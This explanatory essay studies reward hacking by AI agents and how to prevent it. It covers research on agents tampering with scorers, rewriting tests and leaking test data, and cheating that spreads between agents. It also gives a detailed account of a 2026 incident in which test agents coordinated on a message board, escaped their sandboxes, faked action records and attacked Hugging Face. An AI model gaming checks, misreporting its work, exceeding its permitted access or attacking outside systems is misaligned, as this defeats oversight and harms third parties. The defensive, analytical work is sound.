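A solvable task can still teach a model to cheat if its evaluator is weak. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four exploitable scenarios, and in all of them models learned to exploit the weakness through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat. In one scenario, models submitted code to a simulated grading system and learned to alter the score directly.

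### Searching during a run

Retries work as a search because each failed attempt adds text to the prompt that influences the next attempt. The search ends at the first attempt that scores well enough, whether or not it involves cheating.

Alexander Pan and colleagues named the result in-context reward hacking in 2024 and distinguished two forms. In the first, the agent refines its outputs. For example, an agent might write payment reminders for the invoice company and see how many customers reply to each one. Over several rounds, it might make the subject lines more alarming, until they threaten legal action that nobody has planned. These reminders would get more replies, but they would also frighten more customers needlessly.

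In the second form, the agent refines its course of action. If it tries to issue a refund and gets an error because the amount is above its limit, it might split the refund into several smaller ones. The agent doesn't need a numerical score for this, since an error message is enough feedback to steer it towards something the company meant to prevent. The first form requires only that the agent be allowed to send text and see how it does, while the second depends on what else the agent can do. An agent with no other way to pay the refund couldn't get around the limit.

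*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) measured how feedback affects cheating in four OpenAI models. In the main task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that research it hadn't done appeared complete. After each attempt, the model was shown its reward. If this was too low, the harness asked it to reflect on how to improve, then let it try again with its earlier attempts still in the prompt. The smallest model, gpt-4o-mini, never edited the checklist in 10,000 runs of one attempt each, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

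The reflection evidently mattered more than the number of tries. No successes in 10,000 attempts implies a chance of less than about 0.03% per attempt, so even twenty independent attempts would find the cheat in fewer than 1% of runs.

Honest work could never earn a high reward in this task, so an agent could get one only by cheating. If an honest route had existed, the agent might have found it first. Reflection alone never led gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini to the most extreme cheat, rewriting its own reward function.

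If an agent finds a way to cheat while it runs, training it on its successful attempts can make the cheating permanent. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained gpt-4o-mini on high-reward attempts it had reached through reflection. In two of three repetitions of the experiment, the trained model rewrote its reward function, though very rarely. It never did so after training on single attempts. These were small experiments, but developers do train models on the successful outputs of earlier runs.

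### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent that searches for improvements for long periods without supervision may evaluate its own results. Park and Choi (2026) tested the consequences in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* Their agent edited a website over six rounds to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator that the agent couldn't access computed the number of sign-ups from features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps in the form.

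Park and Choi kept the agent and its tools the same and varied only how they decided whether to keep each change. In some runs, they relied on the agent's own claim of improvement. In others, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. In the rest, they used the simulator's sign-up count. They ran each arrangement three times, for a total of 54 rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

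| Who decided | Accepted changes that didn't help | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three arrangements started from 33.3 sign-ups, and the figures are averages. The self-grading agent improved the site quickly, then slowly made it worse. In one run it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds, then added customer testimonials and similar additions that brought them down to 91. The stronger model caught many bad changes but also rejected 38% of the real improvements. It made no mistakes in a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files. The self-grading agent still accepted useless changes half the time in that task.

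This was a pilot with one agent model, and the simulator's formula determined what counted as an improvement. Testimonials might work well on real customers. The agent followed ordinary marketing advice that was wrong for this simulator, so it doesn't seem to have cheated. But a manager who read only the agent's own account would have seen six improvements in a row. Jane Pan and colleagues found something similar with essays in 2024. According to Park and Choi, repeated revision raised the score from a model evaluator while the essays' actual quality stagnated or declined.

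The simulator's count was also only a proxy for the real goal. It rewarded the agent for removing the step where new users verify their email addresses, a change that a real company might regret.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also starts to misbehave in other ways. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments used in developing Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's results on all of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour worsened sharply when it learned to cheat. It even sabotaged safety research, which nobody had trained it to do.

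The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. One plausible explanation for why strict prompts increase sabotage and lying is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a clear prohibition learns to defy instructions in general, while a model without the prohibition learns only to cheat.

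The researchers supplied the hints, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do the same without them. Harmful behaviour also doesn't always come with wider aims. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated later, its models attacked real systems, but the company found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

### From one agent to the next

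Cheating can also spread without training if agents can read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid forbade the agents to write code to suit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

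Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the file marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

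Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations: that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a teammate's cheat gives them working code to adapt. There is evidence for the first because the lone agents cheated without seeing anyone else's code, and for the second because most agents in the reviewer experiment saw a cheat that had not been approved.

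A warning from an honest teammate helped most if it came early. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

The effect mostly stayed within a conversation. When agents got a second problem and an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

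Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and many agents in the same network would then cheat without copying each other. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

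These were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't establish how often this happens in a working company. They do show that a seemingly harmless permission, to read a teammate's file, can greatly change how an agent behaves. Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

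### How common is cheating now?

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

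| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The definition is fairly broad and includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The margins of error are also wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in the table mean little. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to dismiss as error.

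How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often five models went outside the scope or broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). UK AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because it used another model to look for the cheating and may have missed some.

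In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. Every model had the same harness and tools. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while two Claude models never cheated. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of runs.

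Ozer and Nti's instructions were less clear than Vaid's. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, the agents didn't cheat in any of 280 runs with seven models. Some of the earlier cheating may therefore have happened because agents guessed wrongly which instruction mattered more. Telling agents that they had failed repeatedly, or threatening them with shutdown, had no statistically significant effect after correction. Such messages are "pressure" in the everyday sense, but they don't select for high scores as training and retries do.

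The agents in that experiment had identical authority, but their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 86%. An agent's authority limits which cheats it can carry out but doesn't determine how often it uses them. UK AISI thinks much depends on how developers train their models, including training meant to align them with human intentions, as well as on how capable the models are. Anthropic's tests are consistent with this. In its recreation of a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, though it is cautious about how far simulation results apply to real systems.

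At a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent given 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's would still cheat on about eight. The damage would depend on what the agent was authorized to do.

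## The July 2026 case: OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have both published detailed accounts, so the case is an unusually good test of the four-premise argument. The agents found a way to cheat within hours, much as the premises predict. The break-in is harder to explain because it did not improve their scores.

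### From the first notes to the break-in

The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. However, they could all install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

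In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in the shared service, and some found a way onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed both late that month. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

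The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders handling the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough without also asking why the agents kept looking for a way out. The July shutdown interrupted them, but they rebuilt their board about a day after testing resumed.

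The outside researchers came from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board to help one another cheat, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

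On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. The company had informed law enforcement but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible.

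OpenAI also did not know that its agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence of their involvement on 20 July, after an alarm about its own network, and disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI then shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

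### Hard tasks, long runs and missing safeguards

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this set was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Many of them may be impossible for an honest agent to score on, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness.

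The 93% figure doesn't prove that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat, because an agent that is stuck keeps running and has more time to find the board than one that solves its task and stops. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when it allowed them more reasoning, in some cases far more than its products offer. This finding is ambiguous in the same way, because a longer run gives an agent both more attempts at the task and more time to explore. METR's account of how the board began is more direct evidence. The agent that started it had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas.

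OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It later tested how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. The drop resembles Ozer and Nti's result, in which one clarifying sentence stopped the cheating. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so it isn't clear how much the instructions contributed.

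No one watched these runs closely, either. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, but the agents' reasoning was explicit enough to make it believable.

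### Were the agents after the answers?

OpenAI (2026) first said on 21 July that models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Its technical report in August gave much the same explanation, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which would make the attack an elaborate case of leakage.

METR and Redwood found that within hours of the board's first message, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But their instructions had warned that they would fail if they used anything other than the specified weakness, and the ExploitGym paper describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. The agents therefore expected the evaluator to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

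The attack grew out of this effort. The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for material from other runs that might show how the evaluator worked, so that they could trick it. METR and Redwood examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on 11 July. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the evaluator or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The evaluator was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

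Most agents evidently had both reasons. The sorting is also rough, because an AI model did it and the researchers had no time to check it carefully. Records of other attempts could have helped agents understand the evaluator as well as find answers. Still, METR and Redwood said firmly that learning how to trick the evaluator was the main reason for the attack, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

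OpenAI has since accepted much of this. In the account published with its technical report, it acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it. It also reveals that the check the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's version of the evaluator looked only at the flag, so an agent could have submitted one on the first night and received full marks.

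Some agents also practised tampering with the record of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain results that an agent faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the researchers saw no agent succeed in rewriting the record of what it had already done.

OpenAI set many of the limits on METR and Redwood's evidence. The company chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well the safeguards worked. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says the company made no important cuts beyond those noted there.

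The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these summaries may be too charitable to the agents. Their account of what the agents were trying to do that week is still better supported than OpenAI's first account. OpenAI's own statements are the only evidence of why the model behaved this way.

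### Which premises held

OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, but its evaluator accepted a correct flag from any source. A model that cheated could therefore score as well as an honest one on the solvable tasks and better on the impossible ones.

The agents also searched extensively. Training had already rewarded similar behaviour, and OpenAI now ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days. The board let any agent use what another had found, so their many separate searches worked more like a single search. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to collect information about the evaluator for the others. This is odd for an agent that wants a high score for itself, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because their records already showed that they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have.

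OpenAI formally allowed the agents only to run commands in a sandbox and install software. The permission to install software mattered most because it gave them access to a service shared with every other agent, where they could leave messages just by requesting software. Previously unknown flaws in the service then let them reach the internet, and other people's exposed credentials let them write to Hugging Face accounts. This access counts as execution authority even though OpenAI never meant to grant it.

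The fourth premise, that nobody catches the behaviour before it is rewarded, fits this case less well. Nobody stopped the agents in time, but the break-in was never rewarded. OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". A search guided by actual scores should have settled on the easiest successful cheat, which was to submit the flag. The agents were wrong about the evaluator, so they did not submit it.

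The four premises explain why the agents cheated, but not why they went on to attack another company. To explain the attack, we must add that an agent responds to the evaluator it expects, which may not be the one it has. Højmark and colleagues measured this kind of dependence on a model's beliefs about its grader, and here it appeared outside an experiment. The warning about using other methods was a sensible rule for a benchmark, but because nothing enforced it, it may have pushed agents that already had the answers towards tampering. Without the warning, OpenAI might only have ended up with inflated test scores, perhaps without noticing.

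### Two other incidents that summer

The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents more authority from the start. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

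In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people online to pressure the person who had to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm and stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem.

These agents already had the access they needed, so none of them broke out of a sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI (2026) notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but didn't specify what they could use the internet for.

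The other incident involved Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise built around a fictional company whose name happened to match a real web address. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and got into its database.

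Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but several developers were affected. According to CyberPeace's *When the Test Environment Wasn’t a Test*, Anthropic audited 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Record reports that Meta also confirmed an incident. These incidents look more like accidents than reward hacking, because the models were mostly attempting the assigned task, but against the wrong target.

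### Did the agents know they were crossing a line?

OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. This suggests that the agents were only pursuing the goal they had been given, and that the remedy is a better task in a better sandbox. Some evidence supports this. In every case METR and Redwood saw where agents wrote about faking their records, the purpose was to fool the automated evaluator. The agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

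But the agents' reasoning also shows that they recognized the limits they crossed. In the sample that METR and Redwood checked, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was within it. One agent decided to continue after writing: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

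Such a limit could still affect what an agent did. OpenAI quotes agents that saw the attack on the board and refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access.

Other agents dropped their objections when a peer told them to go ahead. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no human had approved anything. Vaid suggested that when a teammate's cheat is accepted, agents take that as permission, and something similar seems to have happened here.

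A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour, so "knowingly" needs some caution. The evidence that these agents recognised the limits is still strong, though they could have recognised them and had no aim beyond the test. "Merely" is harder to defend, particularly for agents that gave up their own tasks to help the others. One of them noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. "Merely pursued the goal" describes the Irregular runs much better, where the models had been told that the internet was out of reach and attacked a real company by mistake.

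## Restricting what an agent can read, change and run

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and it limits the damage from reward hacking in the same way.

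In the invoice project, the agent needs to read the source code, change it and run the program. It also needs the test results, which the harness can report. It doesn't need to rewrite a test unless the test is out of date, and it doesn't need a copy of the finished solution. The developer can therefore keep the master copy of the tests where the agent can't reach it, and run those tests there on the agent's finished code. Changes the agent makes to its own copy of the tests then have no effect on the score.

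Thaman built this layout into the stricter version of the Reward Hacking Benchmark. The agent sees three folders: a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, a folder for finished work, and a scratch folder. The scorer checks only the folder for finished work. It runs outside the sandbox and recomputes the answers itself.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It is hard to tell from a high score whether an agent earned it or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes tasks from two existing coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The other adds a second test that contradicts an existing one. Agents are told to follow the description,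 and to stop and explain if they find a faulty test, so any pass counts as cheating.

The 349 larger tasks came from SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in large software projects. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. On the versions with one changed value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the puzzles. It cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and the seven other models in the experiment are now well behind the best, so the rates matter less than how they changed when the researchers altered the agents' access.

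Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from code written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests, which is hardly cheating. But hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. This is unsurprising, because tests often contain details that the description leaves out, and an agent that can't run the tests can't check its work against them.

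Making the tests read-only restored the honest performance, and the scorer reversed any edits that agents made anyway. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less well on models that cheated in more varied ways. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, and only one of the four involves changing a test. In the other three, the agent writes code that recognises a particular test and returns what it expects, gives a different answer the second time it receives the same input, or returns a value rigged to match whatever the test compares it with.

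All of that code is in the source files, which the agent must be able to edit to do its job. Making the tests read-only therefore stops the agent from tampering with them, but it can still game them, as in the invented figures for the invoice project.

### Instructions, retries and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the agents' access fixed. All of their prompts forbade editing the tests. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest, which included instructions to stop if a test was faulty and not to write code to fit that test. With the same change, o3's rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less in the large projects, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a stricter one. A developer can't know in advance how much a strict prompt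 will reduce cheating by a new model, but a file permission works the same way on every model.

Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Whether retries are worth allowing depends on how many of a developer's tasks are contradictory. If a cheat does as much harm as a real success does good, retries do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 37% of tasks are contradictory. If a cheat does ten times as much harm, the limit drops to about 6%. These limits are slightly too high, because Zhong and colleagues also found cheats among the passes on the solvable tasks.

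In the large projects, where prompt wording had mattered less, OpenAI's models cheated far less when they could end the run by flagging the task for a human. The strict prompt had told agents to stop at a faulty test, but the harness made them use a fixed number of turns and answered each failed submission with more feedback. With the option to flag, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option reduced performance on the solvable tasks relatively little.

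Letting the agent flag a task takes no authority away from it. It gives the agent another way to stop when it is under pressure and honest work keeps failing. Somebody has to read the flags, and a developer who treats every flag as a failed job will recreate the conditions at the start of the experiment.

Catching cheats afterwards proved harder than preventing them. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of successful cheats. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the large projects. In one missed case, the task was to stop using some outdated settings. The agent kept giving one of them priority, as the faulty test required, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

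### Locking the scorer

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied agents that improve machine-learning models. Each agent got a workspace containing a training script, the data and the script that computes the final score. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. An agent could raise its score by tampering with the scoring script or by using the test data during training, which is called leakage.

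They compared four sets of permissions. They first tested each set with scripted attacks that tried both routes in every run, with 120 runs for each of two models. Under each set, a given route either always worked or never did.

| Permissions | Tampering | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Always succeeds | Always succeeds |
| Scorer locked | Never succeeds | Always succeeds |
| Test data blocked during training | Always succeeds | Never succeeds |
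| Both restrictions | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |

A developer who fixes only one of the two routes therefore leaves the other as open as before.

Atinafu and Cohen then ran ordinary agents, which they had asked only to improve the score. The agents tried to change the scorer in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. The score was compromised in half of the runs with an unlocked scorer and in none of the runs with a locked one.

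The lock computes the reported score with a clean copy of the scoring script kept outside the agent's workspace. An agent can still edit the copy in its workspace, but the edit cannot change the reported score. The zero is useful confirmation that the lock works as designed, but any agent that stayed inside the workspace would have produced the same result.

The figure of one half is less reliable. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, have 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters and date from 2024, so they are far weaker than anything a company would now use as an agent. The results also combine two agent designs, with 120 runs of each per model, and are not broken down by design. If one design always changed the scorer and the other never did, the rate would be exactly one half. Atinafu and Cohen report a rate of 0.5 for both models, but if each run were a coin toss, 240 runs would split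 exactly evenly only about 5% of the time. The figure may be rounded, but it is not good evidence that a typical agent tampers half the time. The paper also counts any change to the scoring script as an "attempt", whatever its purpose. Some of the changes clearly affected the results, though, because the reported scores in the open workspaces were often well above the true ones.

Locking the scorer made the median run 25% to 31% longer, while blocking only the test data added a few percent. With a control agent that changed nothing, the full set of restrictions added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to active agents triggering more evaluations, each of which the harness has to repeat with the trusted copy. The slowdown would presumably be smaller for a developer who needs a trusted score only at the end of a job.

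### Hardening a workspace where honest work is possible

Agents can complete all of Thaman's tasks honestly, so the tasks test whether agents cheat when they don't have to. They cover cleaning data and training a model on it, tracing faults in logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding damaged datasets. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 second highest at 11.8%. Each model did only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked ones, so small differences between models mean little.

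A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning increases cheating, but it does not isolate the effect. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The gap is too large to be chance, and it appeared in all four kinds of task. However, their later training differed entirely. V3 learned largely from worked examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning without them. R1-Zero's higher rate could come from the reinforcement learning, the missing examples, or both, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. At other companies, models trained mainly by reinforcement learning also cheated more than related models, but these differ in age and ability too.

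Thaman then hardened the environment with four measures, first one at a time and then together.

| Measure | What it changes | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names or hidden codes differ in every run | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The scorer checks intermediate results as well as the final one | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files its current step requires | 4.1% |
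| Hardened boundaries | The scorer runs outside the sandbox, its files are protected, and it rejects malformed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Together, the measures cut exploits by 87.7%, while the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Only the last two restrict the agent's authority. The others make the evaluator harder to game and account for a good part of the improvement. Thaman modelled the starting point on common practice, including SWE-bench, which leaves test files where agents can read them, so it wasn't artificially weak.

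Honest performance held up here, although hiding the tests had reduced it in ImpossibleBench. This is probably because Thaman removed files the agents didn't need, such as precomputed answers, while Zhong and colleagues hid tests that honest agents had been using. Least privilege requires telling these two kinds of file apart, which isn't always easy because one agent may use a test file as a specification while another uses it as an answer key.

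Hiding the evaluator may also lead agents to cheat more. In Thaman's chains of linked steps, exploits rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the scorer checks against something the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can no longer verify their own work, but longer chains are harder in other ways too, so this is only one possible explanation. It recalls the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, mostly to learn about an evaluator they couldn't inspect.

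### Does a locked-out agent stop wanting to cheat?

Restrictions change what an agent can achieve, and these experiments mostly measure what it does achieve. When Thaman removed the file of precomputed answers that o3 had copied, the agent did the same task honestly, which is a good result for anyone who needs the task done. But the model's weights did not change, and nothing in the experiment suggests that o3 would ignore a similar file elsewhere.

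A model that doesn't cheat on easy tasks may still cheat on harder ones. Thaman also made harder versions of each task, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8%, and that of o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

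Zhong and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern in ImpossibleBench, where agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The two results can both be right. In Thaman's tasks, a harder task takes more work to do honestly but is no harder to cheat on. In ImpossibleBench, honest work fails however easy the original task was, and the researchers point out that an agent may need to understand the code fairly well before it can cheat at all. Cheating seems to depend on how hard it is compared with working honestly, and a restriction changes only how hard it is to cheat.

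*From Rebound to Remedy* describes an experiment that suggests how a tendency to rewrite tests can survive early failure. Two small models, which could rewrite their own tests during training, tried to do so from the first steps, but their own solutions failed the new tests. After about ten steps they mostly gave up and tried to solve the problems. Few of those attempts earned any reward, and from about step 25 the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept working on them honestly instead. The researchers could also make the return to rewriting happen sooner by limiting how many correct solutions counted towards training.

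A period without cheating may mean only that cheating hasn't been rewarded yet. If the tests had been locked throughout training, the later attempts would also have failed, and training would not have reinforced cheating. A company that locks the tests only after training cannot prevent that reinforcement.

### Protecting the environments where agents train

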